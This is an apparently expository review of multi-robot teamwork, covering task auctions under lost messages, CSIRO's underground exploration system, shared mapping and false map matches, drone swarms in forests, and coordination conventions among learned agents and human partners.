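Lott and Honary tested this with four simulated robots and ten places to visit. The robots stood still and exchanged messages until they had a stable plan assigning every place exactly once, or until 500 rounds had passed. ACBBA is an auction in which each robot bids for a series of tasks. PI is similar but compares how much each task adds to a robot's route, and DGA evolves plans for the whole team. In HIPC and DMCHBA, each robot works out for itself what its teammates should do.

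| Stable plans in 100 attempts | No loss | Half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | 98 | 9 |
| PI | 70 | 3 |
| DGA | 100 | 4 |
| HIPC | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores are less impressive because every robot knew all the places and starting positions in advance, so each could calculate much of the plan alone. DMCHBA sent no allocation messages in this test, so none could be lost. Exploring robots rarely have such complete and identical information.

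The low scores also overstate the practical damage. When the robots could move and revise their plans along the way, DGA's longest route was only 11% longer with 40% loss than with none. Visiting a place twice wastes time but does no other harm. But two robots that both believe they have the right to enter a narrow crossing could collide, and the benchmark can't measure that risk because its simulator never drops collision warnings.

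Tuning a task auction on a perfect network can make it perform worse when messages are lost. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) varied the number of tasks each robot could reserve. With perfect communication, reserving more tasks reduced the team's total travel because a robot could plan an efficient route through nearby places. When a quarter of messages were lost, ACBBA's total travel rose by 20% if each robot reserved one task and by 65% if it could reserve twelve, probably because reserving more tasks leaves more outdated claims for the robots to sort out.

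The best limit for ACBBA and PI therefore fell from twelve tasks to two. Keeping the old limit increased travel by 14% and the busiest robot's route by 30% for ACBBA, and by 7% and 42% for PI. HIPC still did best with long reservations. The experiment covered 300 layouts but only one level of message loss, with each message dropped independently, so two may not be the right limit during real outages.

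Message loss doesn't always change which method is best. In the simulated rescue missions of *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), two auction methods still made far more rescues than the others when 30% of messages were lost. Each made about 32,000, compared with 22,000 for another method.

### Learned policies that read messages

In some learned teams, each robot compresses its information into a list of numbers and sends it to its neighbors. Training determines both what the numbers mean and how the robots act on them. This can work very well when every message arrives. But Gielis and colleagues point out that these policies are usually trained with all robots synchronized, while real messages get lost or arrive out of order.

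If the software replaces a missing message with zeros, such a policy's neural network processes them like any other message. If, for example, only robots with a clear path ahead sent numbers close to zero in training, a robot that loses contact may speed up.

An obvious remedy is to drop messages during training and include the age of the latest information in the policy's input. The drops need to come in bursts, since a policy trained with independent 10% loss will almost never encounter ten losses in a row. As with domain randomization, this training may make the policy more cautious. It learns to depend less on messages, so it may coordinate less closely even when the network is good.

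Another option is to send information redundantly. In *AgentComm-Bench*, a method designed to tolerate losses completed 21.9% of waypoints in a navigation task when 80% of messages were lost, while methods that sent each message once completed 10.0%. The loss-tolerant method still missed nearly four-fifths of the waypoints, and on a crowded channel the extra copies could themselves cause losses. These results also come from simulation. In 2022, Gielis and colleagues found very few studies that had captured such network effects with large teams.

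### CSIRO's auctions underground

CSIRO's system combined several of these remedies and had to work on a real underground course. Each robot kept a short ordered list of tasks. As Kottege and colleagues describe it, the value of the list was:

S = Σ cⱼ λ^(tⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the reward for task j, tⱼ is the time the robot expects to finish it, and λ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards worth less. A robot's bid for a new task was the most it could add to S by inserting that task somewhere in its list.

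Suppose λ is 0.99 per second and every task is worth 100 points. Robot A expects to finish its current task in 100 seconds, which makes that task worth 36.6 points. It could do a new task on the way and finish it in 60 seconds, but this would delay the current one by 20 seconds. The two tasks would then be worth 54.7 + 29.9 = 84.6 points, so A bids the gain of 48.0. Robot B is idle and could finish the new task in 80 seconds, so it bids 44.8. A wins even though it is busier, because the new task is along its route.

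Exploration complicates the auction because the robots don't start with a common list of tasks. Each robot creates its own exploration tasks wherever known, passable ground meets unknown ground. Two robots with different parts of the map produce different tasks, and agreeing on a single list would be difficult over intermittent links. CSIRO's robots instead treated tasks close to one another as the same task when bidding. To explore an area, a robot had to outbid any robot already assigned nearby.

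There was no central auctioneer, so robots that had lost contact with the base could still bid against each other. If two robots also lost contact with each other, both might do the same task, or one might keep avoiding a task that the other had given up. When they regained contact, they compared records and applied the same rules to decide who had which task. Hudson and colleagues write that conflicts were less of a problem in practice because robots competing for a task are usually close enough to communicate. That seems reasonable in an open cave, but less so in parallel tunnels separated by rock.

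The rewards were hard to set. When CSIRO gave higher rewards for places likely to reveal more space, the robots abandoned narrow doorways for open areas, so the team settled on a fixed reward for exploration. In *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues cite the need to tune CSIRO's rewards for different environments as one reason to let operators adjust how much robots decide for themselves.

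CSIRO's field results don't isolate how well the auction copes with lost messages. In a 2020 cave test, the auction handled most of the missions and the robots generally spread out better than before, but the links stayed good throughout. In the 2021 final, the links failed badly, but the human supervisor intervened a great deal. One of the four ground robots spent 66% of the run on tasks it chose through the ordinary auction, while the others spent 10% to 15%. For most of the remaining time, the supervisor gave them destinations, specific tasks or priority areas.

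### Carrying messages by robot

CSIRO's robots also used software called Mule to store important data and pass it on when they met. Each robot regularly announced what data it had, and others requested whatever they were missing. A report could therefore reach the base even if the robot that created it never had a complete radio route there.

This helped the team in the final. A Spot called Bingo lost contact in the cave section and fell after 22 minutes. Another Spot, Bluey, was also out of contact but kept exploring, briefly connected with Bingo and brought some of its data back. The supervisor sent Bluey toward Bingo's cavern, where Bluey also fell. Bear, a tracked robot, then drove toward them, dropping relays along the way. It connected with Bluey in the last minutes, and the team's final scoring report reached the base with 25 seconds left.

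The base received data in time on all but one of the objects that the cameras had detected, so by that measure poor communication did CSIRO little harm. But Bear, the last ground robot still working, spent the end of the run recovering data instead of searching. In a shorter preliminary run, Bingo fell after about eight minutes, and the team did not recover its data before time ran out.

Robots can also return toward the base to regain contact. At 1.2 meters per second, the speed of CSIRO's tracked robots, driving 200 meters back and then returning takes more than five and a half minutes, or about 9% of a one-hour mission. At the urban event, CSIRO's robots regained contact only near the entrance, and they often gathered there instead of returning to the area they had been exploring. The team later made "return to synchronize" a task in the auction, so another robot with the same data and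 a shorter way back could win the task and let the first robot continue.

*CoCoPlan* (2026) instead schedules robots' communication together with their tasks. In a simulated Subterranean Challenge course, its robots completed 17 tasks with four communication events. Each round of planning took 15 seconds of computation on a 100-point map. Planned meetings need far less airtime than constant contact, but a robot that gets stuck can leave others waiting, and robots may be unable to share a discovery made just after one meeting until the next.

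### Relay nodes

CSIRO's tracked robots carried relays that unfolded after landing, turned themselves upright and raised their antennas. The team had written software to drop the relays automatically when the signal weakened, but it left the software off in competition and had the supervisor choose where to put them, because a misplaced relay could block a narrow tunnel. The team also couldn't test the software properly because it had no regular access to realistic underground radio conditions.

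In the final, one tracked robot came off its tracks in a narrow tunnel and blocked the only alternative route to the cavern where Bingo had fallen. The two robots that carried relays spent less than 2% of the run on manual dropping, but the demand on the supervisor's attention is harder to measure.

Team Explorer's ground robots carried 24 relays in the earlier events and dropped them automatically, based on line of sight and signal strength. But CSIRO had good reason to be careful, because at the 2019 tunnel event its robots had driven over and damaged their own relays, and its operators had lost a lot of time to communication faults. The team later found that dropping relays to the side was less likely to block a passage than dropping them in front or behind.

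Robots can also act as relays. At the urban event, Coordinated Robotics drove one robot in until its video link began to fail, moved it back a little and drove the next one past it. The team can move all of these relays again, but each one takes a robot away from the search.

### What to do when nothing arrives

A robot also needs a fallback for when it can't reach anyone. At the tunnel event, CSIRO's operators mostly directed the robots manually, so link failures severely limited the whole team. By the urban event, the robots could explore alone and return to exchange data, and the most successful ones spent long periods out of contact.

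Robots that avoid collisions by exchanging positions need to start their fallback quickly when messages stop. If two robots approach each other at 1.2 meters per second each and wait one second before reacting to the loss, they get 2.4 meters closer before either begins to brake. A shorter wait reduces the space they need between them but causes more unnecessary stops. Sensors that detect a teammate directly ease this trade-off, but a corner that blocks the radio may block them too.

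## Clutter, terrain and shared maps

A robot's position report is useful to a teammate only if the reported position is accurate. In a motion-capture arena, cameras supply every robot's position in the same coordinate system. *Crazyswarm* describes a typical arrangement for very small drones, in which a base station broadcasts each drone's measured position by radio because drones that located themselves with onboard cameras would have to be much larger.

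Outside the arena, a robot has to estimate each of its movements from cameras, laser scans, wheel turns and inertial sensors, then add them up to track its position. This is called odometry, and its errors accumulate. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree is 1.7 meters off to the side after traveling 100 meters. Overhead cameras don't have this problem, because each measurement is independent of the last.

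Position drift that is harmless to one robot can still cause problems for a team. A robot that has drifted by a meter can still follow a wall because it senses the wall directly. But if two robots have independent position errors of about a meter each, the error in their relative position is typically about 1.4 meters, and they can't safely pass in a doorway by exchanging coordinates. One remedy is to measure the distance between robots directly, as *An autonomous swarm of micro flying robots with range-based relative localization* (Li, 2020) does with radio signals between tiny drones.

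Dust, fog, smoke, darkness, vibration and slippery ground all make odometry worse. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the solution of Team CoSTAR, which came fifth in the Subterranean Challenge's physical final. Its robots ran several kinds of odometry in parallel, based on laser, camera, thermal, radar or wheel measurements. A supervising program checked each estimate, restarted any method that had failed and combined the remaining estimates. This helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, thick dust can disable a camera and a laser scanner at once, but it doesn't affect a wheel counter.

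### How robots build one map

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) means building a map while working out one's position in it. When several robots do this together, each starts with a map in its own coordinates, and they have to join these maps without knowing where the others started. Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, explain the usual steps:

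1. Each robot estimates its own path by odometry and builds a local map along it.
2. The robots exchange short numerical summaries of the places they have seen, since whole maps would take too much bandwidth. If two summaries are similar enough, the robots may have visited the same place.
3. For each likely match, they exchange detailed images or laser scans. The software lines these up and calculates the distance and rotation between the two robots' viewpoints.
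4. An optimizer adjusts all the robots' paths together to fit the odometry and the matches as well as possible, and the maps move with the paths.

In the last step, the optimizer can correct drift that a robot could not have detected alone. If robot B crosses robot A's path at both ends of a long corridor, the two matches determine the corridor's length more accurately than either robot's odometry does.

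A shared map also lets robots reach more of the site. Kottege and colleagues report that CSIRO's ground robots could plan routes over terrain that only a teammate had seen. But if the maps are joined incorrectly, such a route may lead into a wall.

### One false match

Suppose robot A starts at (0, 0) on its map, with distances in meters. Robot B starts 100 meters to the east, but its map also begins at (0, 0). North is up on both maps, so they differ only by a shift. Both robots pass the same junction, which is at (60, 0) on A's map and (−40, 0) on B's. Subtracting B's coordinates from A's gives (100, 0), the correct position of B's starting point on A's map.

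Suppose the software instead matches A's junction with a similar-looking one at (0, 30) on B's map. The subtraction gives (60, −30), so B's entire map ends up 40 meters too far west and 30 meters too far south, an error of 50 meters. If a third robot's map has been correctly joined to B's, it moves by the same 50 meters. Each of the three local maps may still be accurate to within centimeters.

A match can also have the wrong rotation. With a 10-degree error, a place 200 meters from the junction is off by about 35 meters.

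Correct matches reduce the damage but don't remove it. If match k implies a shift zₖ, the simplest optimizer picks the shift t that minimizes the sum of squared errors:

Σ ‖t − zₖ‖²

The answer is the average of all the zₖ. With one correct match and one false one, B's map is 25 meters off. With nine correct matches and one false one, it is still 5 meters off, which is the largest error the Subterranean Challenge allowed in an object's position. A full optimizer can also change the shape of each robot's path, so it may bend the corridors in A's map to reduce the disagreement, even if A had made no mistakes.

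### Rejecting false matches, and when that fails

Pairwise Consistency Maximization (PCM) compares the matches with one another and keeps the largest group that agree. In the example, nine matches imply a shift of (100, 0) and one implies (60, −30), so PCM discards the tenth.

Another approach limits how much any one match can count:

Σ min(‖t − zₖ‖², c²)

With c set to 1 meter, a match that is 50 meters off adds 1 to the total instead of 2,500, and the best shift is again (100, 0). This sum is harder to minimize because it can have several low points. Graduated non-convexity (GNC) starts with an easier version of the problem and gradually reduces the influence of matches that fit badly.

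Both methods rely on false matches disagreeing with one another, which they don't always do in repetitive surroundings. For example, two parallel tunnels might each have a side opening every 20 meters. If A drives along one and B along the other, the software might match four openings in A's tunnel with four in B's, all implying the same wrong shift. If the robots have only three correct matches elsewhere, PCM will keep the four false ones and discard the correct ones.

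Stricter thresholds prevent some of these errors but also reject correct matches, and a team with too few matches can't join its maps. Outlier rejection can't recover matches the robots missed.

Some teams avoid false matches by not searching for matches at all. According to Kottege and colleagues, CTU's wheeled and tracked robots relied on odometry without such matches in the challenge's early events, because it was accurate enough to place objects within five meters. That is reasonable for short runs, but nothing corrects the drift if a run goes badly.

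### Field results

Tian, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM*, tested a system called Kimera-Multi on the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People drove six or eight wheeled robots with cameras through streets, buildings and tunnels for 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers then replayed the recordings in real time on networked robots, which let them compare Kimera-Multi, whose robots share the calculations, with a version that used one central computer:

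| | Robots | Combined distance | Possible matches, central version | Path error, central version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | 8 | 6,753 m | 12,432 | 4.4 m |
| Indoors and outdoors | 8 | 7,785 m | 3,052 | 5.8 m |
| Mostly outdoors | 6 | 6,044 m | 732 | 9.4 m |

The path error is the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true paths. On the mixed route, Kimera-Multi's error was 7.7 meters, or about 0.8% of the average distance each robot drove. This is good odometry by most standards, but an object mapped 7.7 meters from its true position would have scored nothing in the Subterranean Challenge.

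The error was smallest in the tunnels even though they looked alike, probably because the robots found many matches there. Outdoors, some robots travelled the same streets in opposite directions. Their cameras saw different sides of the same objects, so the software found no matches and didn't correct the paths.

On the mixed route, only 27% of the matches that Kimera-Multi accepted for optimization were accurate to within 10 centimeters and 10 degrees. The other 73% weren't all false, since a match of the right place that was off by 20 centimeters would also have failed. By contrast, *COSMO-Bench* (McGann, Potokar and Kaess, 2025) reports that 2.4% to 3.2% of matches between robots were outliers in a 7.07-kilometer set of laser recordings. Laser scanners cover all directions and don't depend on daylight, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different sites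 and software.

Sharing the calculations was also slower. On the mixed route, each round of optimization averaged 174 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for the central computer. In one live test in the tunnels, the researchers let the optimizer stop early, and part of the map ended up in the wrong place. In another live test, two of the eight robots ran out of battery and a third lost its camera, but the other five still produced a reasonable map. A central computer would have been faster, but the robots would have depended on their connection to it.

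More recent field work also shows clear benefits from sharing. *Above and Below* (2026) describes a three-robot team that included two underwater vehicles. Sharing information reduced the vehicles' position errors in all three real environments tested, in some cases by several meters, compared with each vehicle mapping alone. Results were best with a large matching window, with or without PCM, so false matches were probably not the main difficulty there.

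Robots can also align their maps by recognizing each other instead of a place. In *Markerless Robot Detection and 6D Pose Estimation for Multi-Agent SLAM* (2026), two rovers did this in a 40-by-40-meter area, in missions of 42 and 14 minutes. This avoids confusion between look-alike places, but the robots have to meet and see each other clearly. At very close range, the software also estimated a teammate's orientation less accurately than with printed markers.

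Kottege and colleagues report the most impressive map. DARPA found that essentially no part of CSIRO's map from the 2021 final was more than a meter from the surveyed course, and the map covered 91% of the course. CSIRO calculated an average error of about 3 centimeters. Both DARPA and CSIRO measured the distance to the nearest surveyed point, so they would miss some errors along a plain corridor, where a wall shifted along its length still lies on top of the real one. Still, a 50-meter misalignment like the one in the example would almost certainly have shown up.

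### Tests that make matching easier

*CU-Multi* (2025) reports that researchers commonly test shared mapping by cutting a single robot's recording into pieces and treating each piece as a different robot. The pieces all come from the same sensors, and none of them shows another robot from the team. In the field, a passing teammate can end up in the map as an obstacle or hide a landmark that a robot needs.

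Lajoie and colleagues used three real robots on the Canadian Space Agency's imitation Martian terrain, where sand and rocks offer few distinctive features. But human operators drove all three over nearly the same ground, in different orders and directions, to produce as many matches as possible. A team sent to explore would avoid overlap because it wastes time, and would therefore have fewer chances to correct its maps.

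Simulators have started to include these difficulties. *HERCULES* (Garimella, Butterfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a kilometer-scale desert with few landmarks, a forest with repetitive shapes and a city with moving traffic. Its benchmark uses two drones and two ground vehicles in each environment.

### A doorway with a centimeter to spare

CSIRO's tracked robots were 78 centimeters wide and had to fit through 80-centimeter doorways, which left one centimeter on each side. Their main route planner considered positions on a 10-centimeter grid, so the nearest grid point could be up to 5 centimeters from the center of the doorway. The planner would then find no way through, even though the robot could fit.

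Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Passing Through Narrow Gaps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for this in simulation, using 98 doorways between 80 and 85 centimeters wide. It learned to approach with one corner touching the door, to back up and try again if the robot tilted, and to wiggle if the robot got stuck partway through. They then tested it in simulation and on a real robot with a purpose-built wooden door:

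| Success rate | Simulation, 30 trials | Real robot, 15 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Existing navigation software | 0% | 0% |
| Learned policy, started by an operator | 93% | 73% |
| Learned policy, started automatically | 63% | 40% |

The drop from 93% to 73% could be luck. If the true success rates were equal, a drop at least this large would happen about 8% of the time. But the way the real robot failed suggests a sim-to-real gap. Its edge caught on a protruding part of the frame, and its tracks spun on the slippery floor. This never happened in the simulator, which modeled track slip poorly.

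A single robot's failure rate understates the effect on a team, because a stuck robot can block the others. Suppose four of these robots go through a doorway in turn, and any robot that gets stuck blocks it permanently. On average, 3.4 robots get through with a 93% success rate, and 2.0 with a 73% rate. If a stuck robot didn't block the others, 2.9 would get through at 73%. This is a worst case, since a stuck robot can sometimes back out, but CSIRO lost a route in the 2021 final when a robot came off its tracks in a narrow tunnel.

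CSIRO used the learned policy successfully in a one-hour practice run with five robots, but chose a hand-engineered planner for the final. Kottege and colleagues explain that they didn't know the course in advance and didn't expect the policy to work in passages unlike those it had trained on. The new planner kept the grid search but could shift each position within its grid cell to get more clearance. It needed only a usable map and the robot's dimensions, not examples of each passage.

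The final had many tunnels far narrower than the team expected, and Kottege and colleagues write that the planner adapted well. Nobody ran the learned policy on the same course, so the two can't be compared directly. The team had also improved the motors and made the robots slow down near obstacles, which probably helped as much as the planning.

Terrain caused other problems that would not have appeared in a flat arena. In earlier tests, motors burned out when one track lost its grip and spun while the software kept trying to free the robot. Stairs were difficult because a robot at the top often can't see them. The Spot robots' built-in mapping filled the unseen area with flat ground at the lower level, so the stairs looked like a sheer drop. CSIRO's own software treated unseen ground as possibly passable until the robot got close enough to check. In the final, the Spots climbed and descended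 stairs while out of radio contact.

### Crowded and sparse teams

Robots need more space between them when their positions are uncertain. Two drones, each half a meter across, can fly with their centers just over half a meter apart if their positions are exact. If each position may be off by half a meter, the centers have to be 1.5 meters apart. The same floor area then holds about one-ninth as many drones, and a gap that two could have shared may fit only one at a time.

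In *Speed and Density Planning for a Speed-Constrained Robot Swarm* (2023), six robots in the Robotarium spread out before the narrowest part of a passage and got through without conflict, using exact positions supplied by the arena. Real drones have also flown among obstacles without such position data. In *Primitive-Swarm* (2025), each drone located itself and planned its own route among obstacles about a meter apart, at up to 1 meter per second. Among sparse outdoor obstacles, the drones in *An Efficient Real-Time Planning Method for Swarm Robotics* (2025) stayed at least 0.8 meters apart and reached 2 meters per second, faster than they had flown through dense obstacles indoors.

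Performance can drop suddenly as conditions get worse. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) warns that flocks can lose coherence abruptly if designers neglect delay, sensor noise or the way the drones move. A few successful runs at one density are therefore weak evidence that a flock will stay together at a slightly higher one.

In a very sparse team, collisions hardly matter, but robots rarely see one another. *Sparse Robot Swarms* considers ten ground robots that sweep 25 square kilometers of forest in a rough line. If the forest is square, neighbors are about 500 meters apart. Trees hide the robots from one another, and uneven ground makes some fall behind, so they need long-range radio to keep the line.

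### Ten drones in a bamboo forest

A forest combines both problems, because trees force drones into the same gaps and block their view of one another. In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University reported in *Science Robotics* that ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest without GPS or other outside infrastructure. Each drone carried a depth camera, an altitude sensor and a computer. ScienceAlert quotes Enrica Soria, a roboticist who wasn't involved, as saying that earlier swarms had flown either in open space or among obstacles programmed in beforehand.

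*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025) describes the forest flight as a single 65-meter run among dense trees with few low branches. It also lists tests in which the swarm kept formation through an artificial forest, followed a person through a wooded area, and crossed paths while flying to random goals on a circle with a 3-meter radius.

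One successful run of ten drones is better evidence than one run of a single drone. If each drone had an independent 74% chance of getting through, all ten would succeed only about 5% of the time, so each drone's chance was probably higher. But the drones shared the same forest and weather, so their results may not have been independent, and Zhou and colleagues didn't report a success rate over repeated forest flights. Rouček, Pecka and colleagues (2021) complain in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* that robotics papers often leave out reliability and blame failed experiments on technical issues.

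Other swarms have since flown in forests. The four drones in *PACNav* (2023) crossed a natural forest as a group without exchanging messages. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), four drones with laser scanners followed another drone through unknown dense forest at up to 3 meters per second. They adjusted their positions to see around trees, and never collided or lost sight of their target.

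The best evidence on reliability comes from single drones. Karhunen and colleagues summarize tests by Karjalainen and colleagues, who built a single-drone system based on Zhou's algorithm:

| Forest | Version | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,650 to 2,380 trees per hectare, many low branches | Original | 9 of 19 |
| Sparse mixed forest | Original | 8 of 9 |
| Park woodland with undergrowth | Original | 3 of 9 |
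| 650 trees per hectare, many low branches | Improved | 7 of 7 |
| 2,000 trees per hectare, many low branches | Improved | 8 of 9 |

Low branches and undergrowth seem to matter as much as the number of trees, which makes the bamboo forest one of the easier kinds of dense forest. Speed can matter too. Karhunen and colleagues tested a different system. After they improved it, it succeeded in 12 of 15 flights through a difficult forest at a target speed of 1 meter per second, but in only 5 of 15 at 2 meters per second. In an easier forest, it did slightly better at the higher speed, succeeding in all 15 flights compared with 12 of 15 at the lower speed.

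Even a success rate of 8 in 9 is low for a swarm that needs every drone. If ten drones with that reliability failed independently, all ten would get through only 31% of the time, not counting collisions between them. Soria also wanted tests in cities, where drones would constantly meet people and vehicles.

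## Partners, people and conditions that change

In a city or a busy warehouse, the conditions that a team trained for can change in the middle of a job, whereas a bamboo forest stays the same while drones fly through it. Researchers call such changes nonstationarity, which has three main causes. The physical world changes, as when wheels wear down or a dry floor gets wet. Other agents learn new behavior, or someone replaces them. And people respond to the robots, for example by stepping in front of one once they know it always stops.

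These changes require different defenses. Domain randomization can prepare a policy for a range of wheel wear, but it usually doesn't vary the teammates' behavior. Pedestrian recordings made before the robots arrived show how people walk, but not how they will treat robots.

### How one robot's update changes another's environment

For two robots, the joint dynamics are T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). Robot 2's policy picks a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | s), so from robot 1's viewpoint the world follows:

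T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over robot 2's actions

If robot 2's policy, π₂, changes in a way that affects the outcome, T₁ changes even though T stays the same. In a larger team, the joint policy of all the other robots takes the place of π₂.

Suppose robot 1 drives into a crossing as robot 2 approaches, and they collide unless robot 2 waits. If robot 2 waits 95% of the time, the risk of a collision is 5%. If an update makes robot 2 wait only 40% of the time, the risk rises to 60%. Driving in is now a bad choice for robot 1, even though robot 1, its software and the crossing are unchanged.

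During training, the behavior of an agent's partners changes constantly because all the agents are learning at once. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favors paper, the other learns to play scissors, which gives the first a reason to switch to rock, and so on. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that this "moving target problem" gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies.

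The problem disappears if the other agents stop learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that ordinary single-agent methods are then enough, even if the other agents act partly at random. But policies trained together adapt to one another, and their training doesn't test whether they work with other policies.

### How private conventions form

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor. They get past each other if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they block each other. Early in training they choose almost at random. If robot 2 happens to keep right 55% of the time, robot 1 succeeds 55% of the time by keeping right and 45% by keeping left, so it learns to keep right more often. Robot 2 then succeeds more often by keeping right, and eventually both always do. If the early choices in another training run happen to lean slightly left, both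 robots learn to always keep left.

Each team succeeds 100% of the time with itself. If half of all training runs end in each convention, two robots from randomly chosen runs succeed only half the time. With k equally likely conventions, they succeed 1/k of the time. If the conventions aren't equally likely, and convention i arises with probability pᵢ, the success rate is:

Σ pᵢ²

Even if 90% of training runs produce robots that keep right, randomly paired robots from different runs still fail 18% of the time. The problem grows with the number of conventions and the number of robots. Suppose robots need separate conventions for corridors, doorways and elevators, each with two equally likely options. Two robots from different runs then agree on all three only one time in eight. Four robots from four different runs also have a one-in-eight chance of all agreeing on the corridor convention alone.

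Testing agents with partners they didn't train with is called cross-play. Let J(A₁, B₂) be the score when the first agent comes from team A and the second from team B. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams as:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Team A's self-play score is J(A₁, A₂). In the corridor, self-play averages 100% and cross-play between separate runs averages 50%, so the team loses 50 percentage points with no change to the robots' hardware or the building.

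### Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a version of the corridor problem in a simplified form of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that had trained only with other agents had usually learned to coordinate with traffic in only one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They kept colliding with human players until the humans gave way.

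The experiment compared agents trained with copies of themselves, agents trained with a changing population of agents, and agents trained with a model of human play that imitated recordings of people playing together. Sixty people recruited online each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model outscored both other kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

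Their advantage was larger with a simulated human than with real people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them. When an agent kept to one route when carrying soup, for instance, players learned to stay out of its way. A trial with human partners can therefore make a rigid agent look more cooperative than it is.

In the card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and must share information through a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own training partners but 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about a certain color to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint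 to mean "play your second card".

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) extended the test to larger groups in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They trained agents in 21 simulated games and then mixed them with unfamiliar agents in more than 80 test scenarios. They give the example of a carmaker that can't know whether its self-driving cars will make up a small minority of traffic or most of it.

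Some groups did well among themselves and much worse with strangers. In two of the Melting Pot games, agents trained to maximize the group's reward had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. In a chemistry game, agents had specialized in different roles, and scores were low when copies of a single agent filled every position. A robot fleet could have the same trouble if it replaced a broken specialist with a copy of another robot. Low scores in the cooking games are not transfer failures, because no method beat random play in those games even in training.

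### Robots with unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating without prior coordination. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies it with drones and four-legged robots that chase targets twice as fast as they are. Three pursuers have to catch two targets, so they must cooperate to trap them.

In one test, a trained drone worked with two teammates drawn from a pool of four unfamiliar policies. These policies were reasonably competent and had caught a single target 62% to 98% of the time in separate tests. Two methods that had trained with a fixed team still succeeded no more than 40% of the time, while Li and colleagues' method, HOLA, reached 82%. HOLA keeps adding partners to its training pool and trains most often with those that cooperate worst.

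When the obstacles were also in new places, HOLA's success rate fell to 44%, compared with 43% for the best competing method. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so the difference is two runs. Training with varied partners helped a great deal in a familiar arena but very little in unfamiliar ones.

Another test changed the team mid-run. HOLA's four-legged robots caught 57% of targets in a familiar layout, with a collision rate of 40%, and 63% in new layouts, with a collision rate of 33%. An unfamiliar place can be easier than the testbed. Here, the new layouts had three obstacles instead of one, which gave the pursuers more corners to trap targets in.

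Li and colleagues also ran the policies on real drones and robots without further training, but they did not report separate success rates for those runs. Motion capture supplied the positions and a central planner ran the policy, so the runs still relied heavily on the arena's infrastructure.

Other systems also tolerate changes in team size. A policy trained on three robots in *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) still completed its task in simulation with six, nine and twelve, though performance gradually declined. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), one of five agents carrying a table lets go and walks away, and the other four spread out and keep carrying it. This works because each agent takes the current list of teammates as an input at every step. But if four agents can't lift the table, no rearrangement will help. *Physical AI* (2026) notes more generally that a departing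 robot may take away a sensor, a gripper or physical support that the others can't replace by reassigning tasks.

The best physical results come from a team with an explicit convention. In *Heave-Ho* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), humanoid robots carry tables and boxes together without a radio network. A leader says the next action aloud, such as "lift". The followers recognize the word, and all the robots begin at the next slot on a shared schedule. The slots are far enough apart that small differences in when each robot hears the command don't matter.

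These teams succeeded in 92 of 100 real trials. The controller had trained only with pairs of identical robots, but teams with four robots, a different model of humanoid or a human member succeeded in 37 of 40 trials. A person can join because the convention is a short list of spoken words that anyone can learn. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested a method in which each robot chose actions from its own view, with nothing to align their timing. It failed all 40 trials of four carrying tasks, half of them in simulation. It succeeded only in a brief handover, in six of ten trials.

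The system still needs a fairly quiet place, and the real trials started from nearly the same positions each time. People probably also chose the actions in many of the 92 successful runs. The hardest task in that count succeeded seven times in ten. At a narrow door, the robots' own planner succeeded only six times in ten, compared with nine for a human operator.

### Robots with human partners

Carrying something with a person is harder to script because the person doesn't follow a schedule. *Cognition to Control* (2026) tested a humanoid that carried loads with people, with five trials of each task. A better training method raised successes from two to five on one task and from two to four on another. If the methods were equally good, a combined improvement this large, from four successes out of ten to nine, would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

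In a small study in *HRIBench* (2026), a robot arm had to respond to gestures, help retrieve objects and work around a person's interference. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it practiced on simulated interactions first, it succeeded in 13, still fewer than half.

*Co^2Gen* (2026) reports that robot policies tended to do better when a person controlled the other arm than when another autonomous policy did. It attributes this to people being better at noticing signals and adjusting to them, much as Carroll and colleagues had suspected in Overcooked. So success with a human partner doesn't show that two such robots could work together.

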